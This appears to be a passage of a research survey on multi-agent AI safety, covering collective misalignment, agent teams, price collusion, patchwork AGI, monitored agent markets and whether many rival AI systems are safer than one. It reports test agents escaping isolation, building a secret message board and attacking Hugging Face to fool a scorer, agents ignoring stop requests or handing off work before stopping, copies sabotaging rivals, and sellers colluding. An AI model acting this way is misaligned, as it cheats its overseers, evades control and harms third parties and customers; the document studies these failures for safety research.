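An agent can also break a rule because of what others tell it, even if no single message asks it to. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, developed a way to find the messages responsible. Let *h*(*S*) measure how strongly a model leans towards a forbidden action after reading a set of messages *S*, and let *M* be the whole conversation. Each message *i* then has two scores:

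- Its necessity is *h*(*M*) − *h*(*M* without *i*), the support that disappears if someone deletes it.
- Its sufficiency is *h*(*i* alone) − *h*(no messages), the support it provides by itself.

Suppose two agents separately report that maintenance work makes it fine to switch off a system's security log. Either report is enough to persuade a third agent, so each has a necessity of zero: deleting it alone changes nothing. An investigator who checked only whether the violation would have happened without each message would conclude that neither caused it. Chidichimo's method therefore also tests combinations of messages, looking for the smallest set whose deletion removes most of the support.

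He first tried it on 1,670 conversations in which he had planted messages that supported a forbidden action. Agents took that action in 93% of retests with the full conversation and in 6% after he deleted the messages his method had chosen. When he deleted only the most necessary message, they still took it in 45% of retests. When three messages each gave enough support by themselves and he deleted one, they took it in 99%.

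In another test, agents preparing a software release wrote their own messages and were required to keep the log on. They switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Chidichimo could analyse 485 of these. Deleting selected messages cut the violation rate from 98% to 9%. In 61% of the 485 cases, at least two messages were each enough on their own to cause the violation. This resembles the robust processes that Critch described, because removing one contributor doesn't change the outcome.

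The failure did not occur in a second task, where agents had to wait for an independent desk to check a customer's identity before approving a refund or releasing data. None of 1,800 decisions broke this rule.

The method also doesn't distinguish bad decisions from good ones. In recorded games of *Among Us*, where players try to identify hidden impostors, Chidichimo also deleted the information behind correct votes, and votes for the same impostor fell from 92% to 54%. People must first decide which actions to prevent, and they may not anticipate every harmful one.

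### Teams that catch their members' mistakes

People have long built fairly reliable organisations out of unreliable members, for example by having auditors check the accounts. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applied this idea to a team of agents that writes documents. One agent drafts the text. A second checks every claim against the sources. A third cannot see the sources and judges only whether the draft is clear and well argued. The software enforces these limits, so the third agent could not look at the sources even if it tried.

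Across 474 writing tasks, the checking agent judged 52% of the drafts it reviewed to be fabricated. The team completed 69% of its projects, and successful ones took an average of 4.3 rounds. Quality scores rose by 79% between the first draft and the accepted one. In one case, Waites asked for a literature review that the available material could not support. The team first tried to invent one, but after five rounds of criticism it refused and suggested alternatives without being told to.

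These results are promising, but Waites did not compare the team with a single agent, or with a team whose members could all see everything. The 52% figure is the checking agent's own verdict. All the agents used Claude 4.5 models, and the system wrote the paper about itself under Waites's direction.

Waites's results are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues, whose teams also divided their work. In Waites's team, one agent's whole job was to look for unsupported claims, and a draft could not go forward until it passed that check. Shen's coding agents reviewed one another's work in addition to doing their own, and mostly ran the existing tests and approved it. In the consultancy, the other agents could leave an agent that objected out of later emails. A checker seems to need the relevant evidence and the power to stop the work.

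Agents can also make worse decisions when information is divided among them. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, while groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36% of the time.

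Adding better-behaved agents to a group does not reliably help either. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) varied how many agents in a group of ten were instructed to behave ethically, and measured problems such as the suppression of dissent. Groups with more of these agents had fewer problems when they spoke English (an effect of 1.84 standard deviations) but more when they spoke Japanese (0.77). The Japanese result did not hold for every model tested, and Fukui changed the agents' instructions, not their training.

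### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate cybersecurity problems and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of the problems were impossible to solve in the intended way. Some agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for others, creating an unauthorised message board.

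Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

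The agents organised themselves without being told to. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. The agents also developed signals for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan. They sometimes got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to stop.

Some agents ran experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the other agents. This made the group look more like a single system by the test that treats the twins Anna and Betty as one agent. But those recruiting volunteers often looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose, so these volunteers may have given up very little.

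METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to cheat on the test. They had found a way to work out the answers but thought that an automatic scorer would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack gained them nothing.

Many agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, but they expected it to be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated another agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as permission. Others refused to take part, and one reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical". OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of communicating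 with each other began in training, where it had taught models to work together on shared tasks.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The incident therefore shows what misbehaving agents can do together, but it is weak evidence that safe agents become dangerous in a group. A better test would be to show the board to agents that were following the rules and count how many joined in.

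OpenAI also ran these tests without the protections it uses for its products. It later found that its production setup could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In July, however, nobody connected the agents' activity to the break-in until a week after it had ended.

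METR's conclusions depend partly on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, because people could not read all of the more than one thousand very long transcripts in six days. The model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. It sometimes described other agents' behaviour too charitably. The investigation did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI itself.

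Anderson thinks that safe agents often form unsafe groups. He cites work showing that a group can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does. For example, each agent might stop when told to, but first hand its unfinished work to another agent. He also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across separate test runs, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones to do this.

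### Agents with conflicting instructions

Each of Shen's consultancies worked for one client, and OpenAI ran every agent that used the message board, so both are single/multi cases. Critch worried mainly about multi/multi cases, where the principals want different things, and researchers have studied these less.

Anthropic ran an experiment with groups of three copies of the same Claude model. It told each copy to rewrite the same shared program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 groups for each model and let each group work for four hours.

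The agents soon found that someone kept undoing their work, and usually assumed it was deliberate. They shut down one another's programs, disguised their own and locked rivals out of the computer. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours, while 98% of runs with the more capable Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In a typical truce, the agents realized their orders conflicted, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. But some Mythos groups reached a truce only after one agent had locked out the others, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can also use force more quickly.

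A truce is a good result if the three instructions came from colleagues who had not coordinated. If they came from rival companies, each company's agent would have stopped doing what the company wanted, and the company might tell its next agent not to negotiate. The three agents also ran on the same model, which may have made it easier for them to understand one another. Anthropic's result shows that agents can end a pointless conflict, but not that they would do so if their principals wanted to win it.

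### Sellers that stop competing

Suppose two shops pay 10 for the same product and customers always buy from the cheaper one. If one charges 15, the other can take all the customers by charging 14, and the shops keep undercutting each other until both prices are close to 10. Most ordinary pricing programs learn to undercut each other in this way. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models do too in *How language model agents reshape price competition*.

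Whether prices stayed high depended on how a company set up its pricing agent. Two agents that chose a price every round, after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices well above cost. Other agents saw only a summary of past results, centred on their own profits, and every 25 rounds they chose a range of prices and the probability of charging each one. Two of these agents moved towards competitive prices. When one agent of each kind competed, one sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, which kept both prices above cost. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the reason for high prices.

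Both agents serve their sellers here, since both sellers profit. The agents cooperate at the customers' expense, whereas in the example of two companies deciding whether to rush their products, the owners lost because their systems could not cooperate. Better cooperation between aligned systems is good for everyone only if the people it affects have a say in what the systems agree to.

Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without any channel still matched one another's public prices to the penny.

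Collusion between AI sellers may be fragile in less uniform markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 36% above the competitive level with three patient language-model sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Language models failed to keep prices up at all when they faced an older kind of learning program, which could not interpret their signals. A market in which many companies use different software might protect customers better than one in which three companies all buy agents from the same developer.

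Agents that can agree on prices may still fail to share a resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents each had to maintain their own electricity supply and could draw on a common reserve. They took more than the reserve could replace, which reduced their own later supply, although a calculation showed that sustainable use was possible. Anthropic saw a more extreme version when it asked agents to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million jobs.

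## General intelligence spread across many agents

Most of the teams in these experiments did work that one of their members could have attempted alone. A larger network might be able to do almost anything a person can do, even if no single agent in it could. The most capable system in the world would then be a network of agents with many owners, and developers would have no single general AI to align.

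### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general AI would probably develop as a collection of services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that produces limited results for some task, using limited resources and time. For example, a translation service might know more chemistry and history than any person, but it would use this knowledge only to translate a text and would have no plans for the world after it finished.

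The collection would be general because some of its services would develop new ones. If a farmer wanted software to recognise a rare crop disease from drone photographs, these services would collect the farmer's requirements, then train a model, test it and install it. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. Because AI research is also a set of tasks, he expected services to speed it up without any one system having to rewrite itself.

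Drexler denied that a large set of services would naturally act as one agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into one. A customer can have one service propose a plan and another look for faults in it, and can go to a competitor if either seems unreliable. Someone dealing with a single agent has no such choice. But Drexler accepted that people could combine services into a dangerous agent, and that competition among services might produce one by accident.

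### Why the services might merge

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the idea with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe, and weaker ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

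Ngo argued that some tasks do not divide neatly among separate AI services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's views, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising. He could not see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that did the writing. The parts of an AI system might learn to share such impressions during training, but people might then be unable to tell what each part did.

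Different tasks also require many of the same abilities. Drafting contracts and advising on tax both involve reading carefully and predicting what people will do, so it may be cheaper to build one system for both.

Ngo was also concerned about whatever chose and combined the services. On a long project, this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow its plans for months. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it. He expected companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive could not improve on an AI system's advice, a company might connect its services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value, which Drexler agreed would be dangerous.

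Evidence from language models partly supports both Ngo and Drexler. A single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, which fits Ngo's argument that services with similar needs would merge. But developers often combine models with other models and tools, and give each a limited role. Drexler (2026), in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, argues that such systems have become dominant and that AI is developing in the direction he expected.

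### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, is mainly concerned that a network of agents could become generally intelligent without anyone planning it. The paper defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. The agents in a "patchwork AGI" would meet this standard as a group, although none would meet it alone.

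The argument starts from the uneven abilities of AI models, which may solve a very hard scientific problem and then fail at something easy. Agents also differ in their tools and scaffolding, the software that guides a model through a task. Scaffolding that makes an agent better at one kind of work can make it worse at others, so agents become specialists even if their underlying models are similar.

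Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report:

1. Agent A, which coordinates the work, asks Agent B for data.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, takes figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

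In the example, none of the four agents could have produced the report alone.

A team can do more than its best member if its members fail at different things. Suppose three agents can each do 60% of some large set of tasks. If their failures are independent, 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the tasks can be done by at least one agent. If they all fail at the same tasks, the team can still do only 60%. But handing work from one agent to another creates chances for error. If each of the five steps in the financial report has an independent 95% chance of going right, and nobody corrects mistakes, the whole report has only a 77% chance of being right.

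Tomašev and colleagues expect low prices to encourage networks like this. Most tasks do not need the best available model, so a business can save money by sending those tasks to cheaper, specialized models. The agents must be able to find and understand one another, which shared standards make easier. The Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to data and tools, and Agent2Agent lets agents communicate.

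The network of agents will stay sparse if deploying them is expensive. If common standards make deployment almost free, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. A better coordinator might also cause a sudden jump in the network's abilities, because agents that had been available for months could start working together in a day.

### How anyone would notice

A developer can test a new model before releasing it, but a network of agents that grows by itself has no release date to test before. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best teams of agents can do and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. Another sign would be an "intelligence core", a group of agents that keep working closely together.

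Testing every possible team would be impractical. A hundred agents can form about 3.9 million teams of four, and giving one agent a new tool might change what thousands of those teams can do.

It is also unclear which fields a network must master. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) includes a proof that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much each kind of task counts. Suppose a network succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 30% of tasks that need judgment, and the pass mark is 70%. The network scores 78% and passes if coding makes up four-fifths of the test, but scores 60% and fails if coding makes up half. Two regulators who weight the tasks differently could therefore disagree for years about whether the same network is a patchwork AGI.

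### A market with four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade with one another in virtual markets that limit their access to the internet, banks and critical infrastructure. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Agents in a completely closed market would have little economic value, so the researchers favour a market with some connections to the outside world, all of them monitored. They think it may be easier to regulate dealings between agents than to understand what happens inside a single AGI.

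Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards because they do not expect any one to be enough. One layer is the market's own rules. For example, many agents might look things up in a shared database, where an agent earns 5 cents for each summary it adds. A summary that repeats existing entries makes searches slower and less accurate, which costs other agents perhaps 10 cents in total, but the agent that adds it still profits. Under the proposal, agents would pay a fee that rises with a new entry's similarity to verified ones. If the fee is 10 cents times the similarity, an agent has no reason to add an entry that is 95% redundant, which costs 9.5 cents, but can still profit from one that is 5% redundant, which costs half a cent. The fee would need adjusting where repetition is useful, as when several agents independently confirm a finding.

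Each agent would also have to meet minimum safety standards before it could enter the market. One standard is that authorised people can stop it. In a network, that means also stopping the work it has passed on. If someone stops Agent A during the financial report, Agent B may go on downloading filings while Agent D goes on running code. The market would therefore need a record of every job that A had delegated, directly or through other agents. This record would also help with agents that stop when told to but first hand their unfinished work to others.

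Monitoring is meant to catch what these rules miss. Software would map the market by drawing a line between any two agents that exchange messages or payments. Suppose twelve agents out of a thousand begin to send most of their work to one another, buy more and more computing power, and solve problems that none of them could solve before. The software would report this possible intelligence core to human overseers, who could slow it down or pause it. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret so that agents could not stay just below them. But the map would not show messages that agents sent outside the market. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a secret message board.

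The last layer consists of laws and institutions outside the market. A court might hold a group of agents liable as a whole, as it can with a company, and their owners might then need insurance. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage, its insurer must charge at least $10,000 a year to cover the expected cost. If a safety system reduces the chance to 0.2%, the premium can fall to $2,000, so the owner gains if the system costs less than $8,000 a year. Without an incentive like this, careful owners may lose business to careless ones whose agents are faster and cheaper. But insurance does little to prevent a disaster so large that no insurer could pay for it.

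Someone has to run the register of agents, the monitoring and the off switches. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could take control of this infrastructure. If most of the economy depended on one market, whoever controlled it could shut down their rivals' agents and use the governance system to dominate everyone else.

### Whether every agent has to be aligned

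Individual systems would still need to be aligned even with the market in place. Tomašev and colleagues write that agents and other components "must all be individually aligned", and they expect that current training methods will need changes for agents that deal mainly with other agents.

Drexler puts more trust in how the whole system is organised. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes some AI systems proposing competing plans and others criticising them. People choose a plan, and specialised systems carry out limited parts of it under supervision. He argues that this arrangement can be trustworthy without a guarantee that every component is reliable, much as human institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon without controlling their employees' private ambitions.

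Suppose three AI critics each miss one harmful plan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful plan in a thousand gets past all three. If they all run on the same model and share its blind spots, one in ten may get through. Drexler recommends diverse training and limited communication between components, which would make shared mistakes less likely. A company that buys all its agents from one developer would struggle to arrange this, and would depend much more on the developer to have aligned the model.

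Good organisation can therefore make up for some failures of alignment. It is necessary even when every agent is aligned, as the two companies that rushed their products show. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) conclude in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that people have to assess the whole system's effects against its purpose.

### Specialists and general models in 2026

Tomašev and colleagues cited most models' time horizons of less than three hours on software tasks as evidence that individual agents were limited. METR measures a model's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

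The three-hour figure is now out of date. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

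The exact horizon is uncertain, partly because models cheat on the tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Even the lower figure is almost four times the old limit.

Progress on everyday work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside those companies. For the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the METR-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A model that can finish a long, tidy test may still need help with an ordinary project whose instructions change halfway through.

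Models are also weaker at tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This weakness is a problem for the patchwork hypothesis because all the models seem to share it. A network can fill one agent's gaps only if another agent has the missing ability. It could hire people instead, and Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the people did only narrow tasks and the network set the goals. But deciding which research is worth doing is not a narrow task, and if people have to do it, they are supplying much of the general intelligence.

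General models have also taken over much of specialists' work. In the financial-report example, one agent that can search, read documents and run code could do all four agents' jobs. The four might still be faster or cheaper, but they would no longer meet the condition that no member can do the task alone.

Whether specialist models remain cheaper to use than a general model depends on the cost of finding them and checking their work. Suppose a general model does a task for $1 and a specialist does it for 10 cents, plus 5 cents for finding the specialist and checking its work. The specialist saves 85 cents. If both models become 13 times cheaper in a year, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, but the extra 5 cents stays the same, the saving falls to about 2 cents. After another year, the general model is cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues expect shared standards to reduce the cost of finding and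 checking specialists, which would help specialists compete.

Large teams of agents have still become common, but many consist of copies of one model. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the same unreleased model. They divided up the work without anyone appointing a coordinator, which Tomašev and colleagues had thought possible. Copies can work in parallel, each with its own tools and memory. But they are likely to have the same gaps, so the attack is better evidence that agents can organise themselves than that specialists can combine into a general intelligence.

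Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of agents that think differently from one another. Their example is stomach ulcers. After an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, most researchers blamed excess acid. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. A thousand copies of one model might all have accepted the study and abandoned that explanation.

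Singer and Garzino Demo add that the AI industry still concentrates on building and ranking single models. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that no single model leads on every benchmark, so models differ somewhat in their strengths. For now, though, the most capable teams seem more likely to combine a few general models than a large number of narrow ones.

### When a network counts as one dominant system

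A network can be generally intelligent without being a single agent. A modern economy can build an airliner, which no one person could, but the economy as a whole has no plan to build one. Tomašev and colleagues allow that a network of AI agents might be a single agent, something like a company with goals of its own, or a market in which each agent follows its own instructions.

*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) mathematically models how loosely connected agents could become a coordinated group. It tracks how strongly the agents' roles reinforce one another. For instance, a coder makes a reviewer more useful, and a good reviewer makes it worthwhile to have more coders. This feedback may have a tipping point, like the nuclear reaction in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison, so a slightly better model might suddenly turn a loose network into an organised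 one. In the model, crude agents can sustain the roles of coder and reviewer but not a whole organisation.

Suppose forty companies run a thousand agents that together manage most of a country's deliveries. One company tells its 25 agents to stop sending lorries to a port. If they stop, and the other companies' agents look for new partners to serve their own customers, the network is still many systems. It looks more like one system if the 25 agents secretly keep sending lorries, or if the other agents sacrifice their own customers' deliveries to keep the port supplied.

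As with the thousand copies of one model, the test is whether the agents would let their own principals down for a shared plan. If they would, and nobody outside the network could stop that plan, the network would be a dominant system. It is not enough that other agents step in when one stops, because separate suppliers in a market also replace each other. When a bakery closes, its customers buy bread from other bakeries.

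| Kind of network | What sets its goals | How to stop a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| One company's team with a coordinator | The coordinator, on the company's behalf | Correct or replace the coordinator |
| A market of agents with different owners | Each agent's owner | Change the market's rules |
| A market with an intelligence core | The core, for its own activities | Break up the core or cut off its resources |
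| Copies that share a goal across many owners | The shared goal | Retrain or withdraw the model they run on |

If a whole network depends on one coordinator, Ngo's overseer problem is close to the original problem of aligning a dominant system. Developers would still have to check that the other agents followed the coordinator and would not replace it if somebody corrected it.

A network's everyday behaviour may not be enough to classify it. The delivery agents might compete over every contract for years, yet all have a reason to resist if the government tried to shut the network down. Overseers could learn more by occasionally pausing part of the network and checking whether agents with different owners worked together to get around the pause.

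## Whether several rival systems are safer for people than one

If several AI systems with different goals are about equally powerful, people might be able to use their rivalry for protection. A system that tried to take over the world would threaten the plans of all the others, so they would have a reason to stop it. States have long restrained one another in this way, and some researchers think a similar balance of power among AI systems would be safer than trusting a single system.

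### The case for many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. They call such a system aligned, a broader meaning of the word than trying to do what one principal wants. If a single system defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a thousand systems survive, about a hundred will be aligned and can speak up for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with a thousand systems. They add that people might form coalitions with AI systems that do not share human values, as small states do with large ones.

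Another argument for having several systems is redundancy, a common safeguard in engineering. An airliner has two pilots in case one falls ill, and a city may send three engineers to check a bridge in case one misses a crack. If a single AI system ran the world, a flaw in its goals would affect everything it controlled, and nobody would be strong enough to correct it. With ten systems, if one were flawed, the other nine could notice and resist it.

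Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere propose an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals and values, in which each restrains the others' extremes and none can dominate (King's College London, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, 2026). They call this diversity "agentic neurodivergence".

They favour it because they believe misalignment is inevitable. Their proof relies on work by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, which implies that no general method can predict everything that every powerful program will do. But this does not show that every powerful program will misbehave. No method can tell whether every possible program will eventually stop running, yet a program that prints one word and ends clearly will. Developers might likewise be able to guarantee something important about one particular AI system. The proposal could still be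 useful if misalignment is only likely rather than inevitable.

An earlier version of *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) argues that the chance of all the systems becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, provided that they are independent and have unrelated goals. For example, if each of ten systems has a 90% chance of being harmful, the chance that all ten are harmful is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But if only one or two were harmless, people would still need them to restrain the rest.

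The researchers also had language models debate provocative questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". A person tried to push commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude towards extreme views. In a separate group of open models, two of the models did this instead. The commercial models' comments formed at most five clusters of similar opinions, while the open models' comments formed more than twelve. King's College London calls the open models the more resilient ecosystem, because they were less likely to converge on one harmful opinion and other agents could influence them more easily.

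Easily influenced models could also be a danger, because a model that others can talk out of a harmful plan may be just as easy to talk into one. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that the open group may have varied more because it had two provocateurs instead of one. The models also only talked, and none had the power to stop another, which the proposal would require.

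It is also unclear who would keep any one system from dominating. The published version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), rules out a central organiser because the organiser would be another agent. The systems would have to preserve the balance themselves, so one that got far enough ahead of the others could end it.

### How many systems have to be aligned

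Suppose there are ten systems, each aligned with probability *p* independently of the others, and people are safe if at least *k* of them are aligned. The chance of safety is

Σ C(10, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ʲ, for *j* from *k* to 10,

where C(10, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* systems out of ten. The result depends heavily on *k*:

| What safety requires | Chance of safety if *p* = 10% | Chance of safety if *p* = 90% |
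|---|---|---|
| The only system is aligned | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| At least one of ten is aligned | 0.65 | Nearly 1 |
| At least six of ten are aligned | 0.00015 | 0.998 |
| All ten are aligned | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.35 |

Ten systems are much safer than one if a single aligned system can protect everyone, but much more dangerous if a single misaligned system can ruin everything. If safety requires at least six of the ten to be aligned, ten systems are safer than one only when each has more than about a 58% chance of being aligned.

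Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that people could survive if a "critical mass" of systems were aligned. In their example, with a thousand independent systems, the number of aligned ones will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. People are then nearly certain to be safe if they need only 50 aligned systems, and nearly certain not to be if they need 150. Having many systems makes the outcome more predictable, but that helps people only if the average system is likely enough to be aligned.

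How many aligned systems people need depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose there are ten systems, and a single misaligned one could release a virus that spreads around the world before anyone can make a vaccine. Having nine aligned systems would then be little help, so all ten would have to be aligned. But if one aligned system can find and repair the flaws in everyone's software before misaligned systems exploit them, one may be enough. If attackers and defenders are evenly matched, the larger or better-equipped coalition will probably win.

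Protecting people is harder than the task in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, where a rival AI has to protect only itself. Unlike people, an AI system can keep backup copies in several countries. Whether several rival systems are safer for people than one may also depend on the kind of attack. Ten systems could be very good at protecting computer networks but unable to stop an epidemic, and people would have to survive both kinds of attack.

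If attack is much easier than defence, each new system adds to the danger, even if it is very likely to be aligned. Suppose each system independently has a 99% chance of being aligned. The chance that all of them are aligned is 37% with a hundred systems and about 0.004% with a thousand. Someone who thinks defence is hopeless should therefore want very few powerful systems, whoever builds them.

An aligned system might also make later ones more likely to be aligned. Its developer could study why it turned out well and publish the method, or use the system to find dangerous flaws in competitors' models. The order in which the systems arrive would then matter, because an aligned system may have years to prepare a defence if it comes first but may be too late if it comes last.

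### Whether the systems would fail together

The calculation assumes that the systems succeed or fail independently. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all are aligned or none is, every figure in the table equals the value for a single system, which is 0.1 in one column and 0.9 in the other. Systems that ten companies build on the same open-weight model might be close to perfectly correlated.

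Partial correlation gives a result between those for full correlation and independence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one shared cause determines whether all ten systems are aligned, and otherwise they are independent. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned and one aligned system is enough, the chance of safety falls from 65% under independence to 38%. But correlation helps when all ten have to be aligned. If each has a 90% chance, the same possibility of a shared cause raises the chance of safety from 35% to 62%.

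Language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

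Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were about the same size. They also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for these factors. Buying AI from several of the best companies may therefore provide less variety than buying it from several mediocre ones.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, using a measure that subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent it. The study also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, so a judge may approve a mistake because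 it would have made the same one.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The study suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods and architectures may explain this.

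These correlations probably exaggerate how much the three models share the same flaws. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and does not happen, every good forecast will have been too high. The errors will match because the less likely outcome occurred, even if the forecasts were made in completely different ways. Some of the answers were also probably in the models' training data. The multiple-choice studies are better evidence of shared flaws, because a model could have identified the right answer.

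None of these studies measured whether the models shared goals. Comparing two models' mistakes in chemistry may not show whether their goals are similar, since models that give different answers may still both flatter their users. Shared training methods could make models' goals go wrong in similar ways. For example, if several companies reward their models for answers that people like, all the models may learn to hide bad news.

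Shared failures are hard to notice because they look like agreement. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when every agent in a group has the same blind spot, a person checking their work sees several confident answers and no objection. It recommends treating unanimous agreement on an unusual or ambiguous question as a possible warning sign, and adding checks that do not depend on similar models, such as human reviewers and fixed rules.

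Making systems more varied can conflict with aligning each one better. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 50% chance of aligning their systems. A new method would raise each chance to 60%, but if all ten used it, they would all succeed or fail together. People would then have a 60% chance of being safe, however many aligned systems they needed. Without the method, the chance would be 99.9% if they needed only one aligned system, 38% if they needed six, and 0.1% if they needed all ten. The shared method is therefore worse if one aligned system is enough to defend people, and better if they need six or ten.

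### Whether rival systems would join forces against people

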